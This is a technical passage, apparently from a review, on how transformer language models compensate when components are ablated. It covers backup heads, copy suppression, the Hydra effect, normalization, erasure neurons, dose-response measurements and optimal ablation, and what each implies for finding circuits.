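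McDougall and colleagues also investigated why the two kinds of head respond to the removal of the name movers. They used the weights to calculate how the name movers' output changes the later heads' attention to 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it more.

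It is less clear what the backup heads respond to in the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues tested the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". Adding more of this direction to the negative heads' queries made them attend more to "Mary". But when the researchers removed it from the name movers' output before that output reached the backup heads' queries, most of the backup heads contributed about as much as before. Some other part of the output must control these heads, and the researchers could not say what it represents.

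The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction in place, and 11.10 often suppresses it instead. McDougall and colleagues estimated that up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss passes through 11.10. The ablation criterion can therefore underrate components that oppose an answer as well as those that supply it.

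### Other models and later tests

These results date from 2022 and 2023 and cover a small model, mostly on one type of sentence. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influence the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression there too, in two of the three heads that most oppose the correct name. In a separately trained version of GPT-2 small, they found a head that opposed the correct name less after they removed the name movers, but it attended equally to both names, so it was not suppressing copies in the same way.

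McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) extended the search to Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in the peer-reviewed version of *Copy Suppression*. They found heads that suppress copies more weakly in these models, and reported that the mechanism behind the Mary and John task does not generalize to larger models. Copy suppression therefore seems more widespread than the particular arrangement of name movers and backups around head 10.7.

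*ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ablated groups of the original heads and reproduced the backup behaviour. Gong and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of about 11% from removing the name movers. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of the heads that respond to ablation were already acting as counterweights in the intact model.

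## How much of a removal later layers repair

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in a small model processing one type of sentence, and suspected that dropout had produced them. McGrath and colleagues then found repair in a much larger model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They measured how much of a removed layer's contribution the later layers restore. Rushing and Nanda studied the same question for single heads on ordinary text.

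### Whole layers of a Chinchilla model

The DeepMind model has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, and shares its design with the company's Chinchilla language models. McGrath and colleagues ran it on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements built to test methods of editing what a model has learned. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, like the one about Honus Wagner. The researchers tracked the logit of the intact model's most probable token.

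"The Hydra Effect" compares the direct effect of a resample ablation with its total effect for every attention and MLP layer. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, because a removal should also damage the input of later layers, as in the first Honus Wagner table. But in the Chinchilla model, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. Outside the late layers, the two measures had little correlation.

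To locate the difference, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in the intact run, ablated one layer, and recorded the direct effects again. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. The other attention layers hardly changed, while several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. They named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows and the replacement is usually incomplete.

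They then ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the changes downstream. For an ablated attention layer $k$, the compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k}\Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l\ge k}\Delta\text{DE}(m^l),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number. For each ablated layer, they fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the layer's direct effect across the prompts.

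The slope of this line gives the share of the lost contribution that later layers restore. At middle layers, it was about 70%, so removing a layer that contributed 2 logits would lower the output by roughly 0.6 logits. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. The fit was best at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers changed. The 92% measures how predictable that change was, not how much of the contribution the later layers restored.

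The best fit also comes from layer 23, where the Hydra effect in the narrow sense, compensation by later attention layers, is nearly absent. When earlier layers were ablated, later attention layers accounted for most of the response, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that stopped lowering the logit. Ablating early or very late layers led to little repair of this kind. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because later layers rely on its output. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

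These results concern only the logit of one token. McGrath and colleagues point out that the attention layer whose contribution grows after the ablation might replace only the lost logit, or it might also replace features that the ablated layer would have supplied to other parts of the network. They thought that telling these possibilities apart would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once. The difference matters for the ablation criterion because a second part of the network carries the same feature only in the second case.

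### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer takes out all of its heads at once, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda expected that smaller ablations might give cleaner results, so they removed one head at a time. They used The Pile, a large text collection on which the Pythia models were trained, instead of factual prompts. Their seven models were the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion. For each head and token, they computed

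$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a resample ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 0.5 to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

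The meaning of a negative result depends on whether the head raises or lowers the correct logit. In the first Honus Wagner table, the formula gives $-2.6-(-2)=-0.6$. Rushing and Nanda call such a result downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head. When a head lowers the correct logit, self-repair is also negative, but it means that later components restore some of that lowering. The formula gives only a net amount, so if half of the later components compensate for a head and the other half depend on it, the result can be zero even though both groups changed a lot.

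In all seven models, Rushing and Nanda found many heads with positive self-repair, mostly in later layers, while early heads tended to show breakage. They averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, because a typical head contributes noticeably to only a few predictions. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP of a layer read the same input, so only the final normalization comes after the last heads, and it must account for that repair.

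Repair was usually partial, and there is no reason to expect otherwise, because later layers do not compare the output with what it should have been. A component that counteracts the removed part, for example, can restore only as much as it was subtracting from the output. Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of the repair is a side effect of other mechanisms, and that some of it occurs only because ablation puts the network in a state that no real text would produce.

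The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token in a plot of four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M over 5,000 tokens. Later layers repaired the removal of heads 22.11 and 20.6 on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from much less than the direct effect to much more. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the change in logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, so later layers may repair its removal almost completely.

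Some of this variation comes from the network, because different neurons do the repairing on different prompts, and some probably comes from the experiment. A resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text, so it removes a different amount of signal each time. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that repair is inherently noisy. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they controlled how much signal they removed and found that most of the later components they tested responded almost in proportion. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task behaved the same way. The larger models were tested only on judging statements true or false, so it is still unclear how regular repair is on ordinary text.

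On some tokens, the self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct logit. This can happen because removing a head usually shrinks the final sum, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. If the correct logit is 10 and normalization scales it up by 2%, the logit gains 0.2, which is more than it loses from removing a head with a direct effect of 0.1.

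No single percentage describes repair well. An average of percentages gives too much weight to tokens on which the head did almost nothing. Suppose a head has direct effects of 2, 1 and 0.01 on three tokens, and later layers restore 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The percentages are 50, 50 and 1,000, which average 367, although the later layers restored only 53% of the total. Rushing and Nanda handled such extreme values by using only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limiting each percentage to between 0 and 100, but the limit also hides cases in which repair exceeds the loss. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported is a slope, which avoids much of this problem, but Rushing and Nanda's plots show that later layers do not repair 70% of every late head's effect.

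### Repair and model size

Neither study shows whether repair grows or shrinks with model size, because removing the same number of heads takes away more from some models than from others. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) instead removed about the same amount from each of six Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed the heads that copy the right name in the Mary and John task until the removed direct contribution reached about 0.8 logits. They then measured how much the logit difference between the two names fell on 2,000 new prompts.

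| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation than before. A smaller removal of 0.5 logits gave similar results. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest was left with a loss of about 0.38.

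The smaller models repaired more partly because their heads suppressed the right name more strongly in the intact run, which left more suppression to lift. The larger models still had backups. At 12 billion parameters, the total direct contribution of the remaining non-suppressing heads rose by only 0.07 logits. Yet when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 most responsive heads at their intact values, the loss grew by about 0.30. Some heads may have changed in ways that offset the backups, but the researchers did not test this. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

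The trend is clear on this task, but the study has only one trained model at each size, and its error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. Repair also depends on more than model size. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair at middle layers of their 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size. They removed whole layers and used factual prompts, so the two figures are for different kinds of removal.

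Gupta and colleagues also found repair when they damaged heads without removing them. They deliberately used a crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to 4-bit numbers. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. Repair does not require complete ablation, although badly rounded weights may also put the network in an unusual state.

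### Cancellation between neighbouring layers

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing an ablated run with an intact one, assuming that in the intact run what a layer writes stays in the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that the next layer often cancels part of it even without ablation. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that two layers add to the stream, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

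In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of around −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. If the two vectors have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart were close to perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries would typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so the opposition is far too large to be chance. It was absent early in the training of the OLMo models and appeared gradually.

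Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied a layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, the similarity often became positive, most strongly in earlier layers, so the next layer added something in the direction of the missing vector. This looks like repair, and they connect it to the Hydra effect, but they caution that complete removal is an extreme state and that the positive response may come from a separate mechanism.

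The cancellation was uneven. In a linear approximation of the next layer, some of the strongest directions in a layer's output disappeared almost entirely, while others grew by about half. A feature along a cancelled direction is available to the next layer but mostly not to later ones, so ablating it may have little effect on the output even if the network has no second copy of it. The feature's direct effect would overstate its influence, and the self-repair formula would count the loss of cancellation after ablation as repair.

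But this cannot be the general explanation, because Rushing and Nanda found repair in GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation between neighbouring layers.

### Whether repair changes the ranking

McGrath and colleagues noted that ablation still gives some signal when repair is partial, and Rushing and Nanda used this to defend ablation as a way to find circuits. Finding a circuit requires identifying which components belong to it, not measuring each one's exact effect. A few components have large effects and most have tiny ones, so even if later layers hide a large share of an important head's effect, the remainder should still be larger than the effects of unimportant heads.

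Whether this works depends on how unequally repair is spread. If component $i$ has a direct effect $d_i$ and later layers repair a fraction $r_i$ of it, its measured effect is $(1-r_i)d_i$, leaving breakage aside. Component 1 ranks above component 2 as long as

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} > \frac{1-r_2}{1-r_1}.$$

If later layers repair the same fraction of every removal, short of all of it, components keep the same order when ranked by ablation effect. If they repair 70% of the effect of removing component 1 and none of the effect of removing component 2, component 1 ranks higher only if its direct effect is more than 3.3 times as large. With 95% repair, its direct effect must be more than 20 times as large, and with full repair it can't rank higher.

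Rushing and Nanda accept that the defence has limits. On narrow sets of text, repair can fully offset a removal or even more than offset it, and when the amount of repair differs between components, those near the cutoff can be misclassified. Circuit studies usually use narrow sets of text, so these limits affect much of the work that the defence is meant to protect. In the Mary and John task, removing all three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by only 5%. In the three smallest Pythia models, removing the equivalent heads slightly increased the preference, so a test based on the drop in preference would classify the heads as unhelpful.

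The defence also doesn't cover components that do little in the intact run. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backup heads came. Ranking by the effect of removing each head from the intact model barely distinguished the backups from the rest. It gave an AUROC of 0.60, so a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time. That puts the backups slightly above the middle on average, although Gong and colleagues describe them as near the bottom. Ranking by how much each head's importance grew after the name movers were removed gave an AUROC of 0.94.

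Redundancy can also hide components that are active in the intact run. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers with four layers and 20 components to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on lists longer than those used in training. Ye ranked the components by gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error responds to small changes in a component's weights, and by the accuracy lost when the component was ablated. On reversal, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. On sorting, the correlation was only 0.27, and in one of the ten trained networks it was −0.18.

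Ye calls components that rank much higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats", because removing them seems to do little. On sorting, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. In one network, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. Differences in importance between components, however large, would not help here, because each component's measured effect is close to zero.

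Ye treats the ablation ranking as the true one and concludes that the gradient overvalues the Bloats. On sorting, however, removing the two most extreme Bloats together lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most extreme "Hidden Heroes", the components with a low gradient rank and a high ablation rank. The results varied widely between networks, but they suggest that single ablation was at least as misleading as the gradient on this task, because the gradient had given high ranks to components that the network needed as a group. On reversal, the gradient did mislead, since removing the two Heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 points and removing the two Bloats lowered it by only 10.1.

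Ye overstates the redundancy in reporting that the joint loss is 14 times what the individual results predict, because that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component instead of the sum of the losses. The sorting networks had about 3.5 Bloat heads each, so if the joint ablation removed only these heads, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points and the joint loss would be roughly four times that. The scoring may also exaggerate the difference, because a list counts as correct only if every number in it is right. Several small losses of confidence can leave the answers unchanged until they add up, as with the accuracy scores that Huang examined. Ye has not tested whether the same pattern appears in large pretrained language models.

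## What does the repairing, and whether it is a reaction

Rushing and Nanda began by assuming that a network detects the loss of a component and responds to it, as the term "self-repair" suggests. They partly gave up this assumption because some of the repair they measured came from the final normalization step, which is only a division. The rest came from later neurons and heads, some of which merely stopped opposing the removed signal. The source of the repair matters for the ablation criterion because only some of these mechanisms involve a second part of the network that carries the same feature.

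### Normalization

For a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only normalization can do any repairing, a short calculation gives the exact amount. Write the correct token's logit as $r\cdot u/S$, where $r$ is the final vector, $u$ is the token's direction and $S$ is the divisor in the intact run. Ablating a last-layer head adds some change $\Delta H$ to the vector, and the divisor becomes $S'$. The new logit is

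$$\frac{(r+\Delta H)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big),$$

because $\Delta H\cdot u/S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the intact divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derived:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, and the ablation lowers the head's direct effect by 0.5. The first term is $0.02\times 10 = 0.2$ and the second is $1.02\times(-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31. Normalization has repaired 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, or 38%, although no later head or MLP layer changed its output.

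This works only if the removal shrinks the final vector, which it usually does. When a head strongly supports the right token, other components tend to support it too, so the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the sum. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on a million tokens and looked at the 2% on which it had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three types of ablation changed the divisor by similar amounts.

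Normalization multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can restore part of a logit without restoring the correct answer. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and another token has 9.8, removing a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit lowers it to 9.5. Scaling both logits by 1.02 then gives 9.69 and 10.0, so the wrong token still has the higher logit. This kind of repair is not evidence that another component carries the removed feature.

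To estimate normalization's share of the repair, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the rest of the repair to the divisor. On the tokens where each head mattered most, the part attributed to the divisor was around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers and models. They also describe this figure as a share of the repair, but the repair is often much smaller than the head's direct effect, so the two shares differ. The 30% is an average of percentages limited to between 0 and 100, so it could mean that normalization restores about 30% of the loss on most tokens, or that it restores more than the whole loss on 30% of tokens and little on the others. Rushing and Nanda recommend reading the figure as a sign that normalization contributes substantially to the repair, and not as a precise measurement.

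### Neurons that stop opposing

McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers that lowered the logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron that repaired the most. This neuron typically lowered the correct logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit on the same tokens, so an analysis of whole layers would not have shown that individual neurons were lowering it.

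Neurons that lower a logit an attention head has raised are called erasure neurons, and the weakening of this effect when the head is ablated is called anti-erasure. These terms apply only if the head's output causes the neuron to lower the logit. If an earlier component caused both the head to raise the logit and the neuron to lower it, ablating the head would not change the neuron's output, so there would be no repair.

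On any one token, a few neurons account for much of the net repair. In LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that a few top neurons often account for nearly all of the layer's net repair. But roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer change slightly, some up and some down, and most of those changes cancel. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired the most, about a quarter of the layer, accounted for only about half of the total change when increases and decreases were both counted.

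The important neurons also differ from one text to the next. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. This may be because many of them are suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens, so the ones that suppress less depend on what the head was predicting. A researcher therefore can't make one list of the neurons that repair a given head and remove them for all inputs.

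### Heads that take over

A later head that begins to supply the missing answer is closest to the ordinary meaning of "repair". Rushing and Nanda suggest that this follows from how transformers build up a prediction, an idea they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer receives a vector that already amounts to a rough guess at the next token, and adds something that reduces the guess's error. Many components can then reduce the same error, and a later one contributes less if an earlier one has already reduced it.

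Under this hypothesis, earlier heads in GPT-2 small add a signal to the residual stream that a name needs copying. The first name mover able to copy the name does so, and its output also signals that the name has been copied. If an experimenter removes that head, the first signal is still present and the second is missing, so a later head copies the name without any part of the network needing to detect the damage.

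In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they multiplied the added output by 3 or 5. This is some evidence for the hypothesis that a head's output marks a job as done. But other heads increased their contribution, which the hypothesis does not predict, and some increased it on some tokens and decreased it on others.

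The backup name movers give some further support. They sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers receive, they started copying names on the Mary and John task too. But this amounts to deleting every head and MLP layer in between, a far more drastic intervention than removing three heads. No one has identified the mark itself, which does not seem to be the direction for "Mary".

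Rushing and Nanda report informally that later layers do not seem to repair previous-token heads or induction heads, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. They also point out that a multi-step job, such as that of the S-inhibition heads, is hard to repeat in later layers because each repetition needs its own inputs. If they are right, redundancy should be more common among heads that write directly to the prediction than among heads that prepare their inputs, and a single ablation would understate the importance of the first group more than that of the second.

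### Why networks repair at all

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed repair, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout may still strengthen repair in models trained with it, because it trains a model to cope with missing activations.

Alternatively, repair may be mostly a by-product of the mechanisms above. A network needs normalization to keep its activations in a workable range, and suppressing some predictions can make it more accurate. Both serve purposes unrelated to ablation, but they also reduce its effect. To limit such side effects, Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization divisor during ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the final vector most.

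Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, all of them intact, and then overwrote some of the numbers in the input. The models often still predicted the correct next number, so a network can acquire tolerance to damaged inputs without being trained on them.

This is weak evidence about ablation. The undamaged numbers in an arithmetic sequence still determine the answer, so the model can succeed because its input is redundant, even if its components are not. Training on clean inputs also differs from training without dropout, because dropout disturbs activations inside the network. Garg and Beck call recovery from corrupted inputs "related but distinct" from repair after ablation. They did remove four, six or all eight heads of a single layer, and accuracy stayed close to its baseline.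 But they averaged the result over the layers they targeted, which could hide one layer that matters.

When Garg and Beck continued training on moderately corrupted sequences, the share of numbers they could corrupt before accuracy fell to 50% rose from 40% to 90%. Some tolerance developed without training on corrupted sequences, but that training greatly increased it. Dropout might likewise be unnecessary for repair but strengthen it. Testing that would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

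### Repair as a proportional response

Deleting a signal shows the network in only two states, with the signal and without it, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on once the signal is gone from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues distinguished between them by varying the signal in steps.

They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Setting the core to the value it takes on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

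They then defined a scale for any value $v$ that an experimenter might give to a core neuron. If the neuron's value is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron has its intact value and −1 when it has the partner's value. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

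At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later direction contributed to the right verdict. A direction here is either a single neuron or a fixed direction in the output of a head or MLP layer. They replaced its value with the value it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. They applied the dose in the partner run as well, so at dose 0 the core has the same value for both statements and anything the direction contributes must come from elsewhere. Between +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

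$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The term "own" is the contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the direction depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, own is −0.393 and $\gamma$ is −0.398. By the fitted line, the neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 logits in the intact run and by 0.39 at dose 0, and has almost no effect at dose −1. A deletion study that removed the core's signal would measure a repair of 0.4 logits, all of it from the weakening of opposition that was already present in the intact run. The neuron pushes against whichever verdict the core supports, so at stronger negative doses, where the core signals the wrong verdict, it helps the right one. In Gemma, when the core took its partner's value, a single neuron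 of this type restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% on false ones. The one examined in Llama made almost no difference.

The core could affect 81 directions, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The paper's abstract describes these 68 as following the straight-line law, but the test was only whether the slope differed from zero. For several of them, the simplest version of the line explained less than a fifth of the variation. The fit improved when true and false statements had separate intercepts, and the median variation explained was then between 82% and 91% in each model.

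Ahmad and colleagues also measured doses of +½ and −½ after fixing the lines, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at those doses. This makes a sudden switch unlikely for most of these directions. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the lines did, so the response may not be exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, and the law no longer applied.

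The size of the slopes appears to be built into the weights. Ahmad and colleagues calculated, without running the model, how closely each later direction's input weights match the direction the core writes to. Across all 81 directions, this match ranked the slopes by strength with a correlation of 0.73. It predicted a direction's effect in the intact run about equally well, so it is not specific evidence about repair. The pretrained versions of the four models showed the same responses, so instruction tuning did not create them.

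### Seven heads in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. This was a useful check because other researchers had chosen the model, the task and the heads. Ten heads of interest lie in layers 10 and 11, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest.

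Two of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded, although Wang and colleagues had listed both as backups. Head 11.10 had a curved response, apparently because it depended on changes in 10.7 as well as on the core. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, the response became close to linear, and a line explained 97% of the variation, compared with 41% before.

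They conclude that the backup behaviour in this circuit is "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model". The evidence supports the claim that the coupling is already active, since the heads respond to the name movers' output in every run. But the heads need not oppose the right answer in the intact run. Head 10.0, one of the original name movers, has a negative slope even though it supports the answer. The slope shows only that its support would be larger if 9.6 and 9.9 contributed less.

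A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an own term of +0.095 and a $\gamma$ of −0.093, so by the fitted line it contributes 0.002 logits in the intact run and 0.095 when the core's signal is gone (dose 0). Ahmad and colleagues count it among the counterweights. In the terms used for the small networks it is also a backup, because it does almost nothing in the intact run and supplies the verdict from another source after the removal. Its positive own term distinguishes it from the layer 31 neuron, whose own term is negative and which therefore gives the verdict no support at dose 0. The layer 24 neuron has information about the verdict that does not come through the core. The same neuron can therefore show a proportional response and be a second source of the answer.

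### How far the dose law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues tested the four large models on a single task, with one measurement at the position where the verdict appears. They selected the directions in advance by looking for weights that raise or lower words such as "true", "wrong" and "illusion". This makes directions that write to the verdict easy to find, but the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays can't be generalized to typical components. They also accept that their results don't rule out a component that is unaffected by the core in the intact run and becomes active only under ablation.

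Their account of normalization seems to conflict with the earlier one. They calculated that it explains at most 4.5% of the measured change in contribution, whereas Rushing and Nanda reported 30%. The 4.5% is the largest value for three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 50 pairs of statements. In half of the cases, the change in normalization would have pushed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. Normalization also can't explain why all three neurons changed sign at some dose, since it only multiplies by a positive number.

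Much of the difference comes from how the studies intervened. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's contribution, which usually shrinks the final vector. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with one from the opposite statement, and on true statements in Gemma and Qwen the final vector grew. They say that their bound does not carry over to deletion.

The 4.5% and 30% figures also describe different quantities. With a ratio of 1.02, the contribution of a neuron that adds −1 to a logit of 10 changes by only 0.02, while the whole logit gains 0.2. Normalization can therefore account for very little of the change in any single neuron but a large share of the repair at the output, where the small changes add up. The two figures are compatible, and a deletion experiment still has to control for normalization.

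### What a replacement value removes

The dose scale also shows why different kinds of ablation give different results. Suppose a core neuron has the value 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and averages 0.5 on ordinary text (these numbers are invented).

| Replacement | Value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact value | 4 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Partner's value | 2 or 4 | −1 | −1 |
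| Mean over equal numbers of true and false statements | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Resample from the same task | 4 or 2 | +1 or −1 | −1 or +1 |
| Resample from ordinary text | about 0.5 | about −2.5 | about +2.5 |

Here a low value means "false", so zero ablation, which is supposed to remove the neuron's information, sends an exaggerated "false" signal whatever the statement. It damages the model's answers on true statements and would probably strengthen them on false ones. Mean ablation removes the distinction between true and false in this example, but only for a pair whose midpoint is close to the overall average. For a pair with values of 3.6 and 3.2, replacing the true statement's value with the same 3 gives a dose of −2. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. For 40% of the sentence pairs in the Mary and John task, mean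 ablation of head 9.6 gave a dose outside the range where the law holds, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

Resampling from the same task leaves the signal unchanged about half the time and reverses it the other half. An average over many resamples may look like a removal even though no individual run removes the signal. Rushing and Nanda instead drew their replacements from general text, so the typical size of the change depends on how the component behaves on unrelated material.

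In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson propose a different replacement value and divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with what other components represent and produce incoherent activations. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributed, and the exaggerated "false" signal above is an example of spoofing.

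To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\; L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. No formula gives the constant that minimizes the average $L$, so they start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. In principle, no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage on average as the best one.

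Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They take this to mean that most of what the usual methods measure is spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a matched sentence containing different names. The rank correlation was 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. Counterfactual ablation needs a matched sentence for every input, which is easy to write for this task but hard for many others.

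Counterfactual ablation shows what happens when a component carries the information from a similar input, and mean ablation shows what happens when it carries only its average output. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do if the component could no longer depend on the input. This is close to testing whether the model can do without the component, so optimal ablation is no better at finding redundant features.

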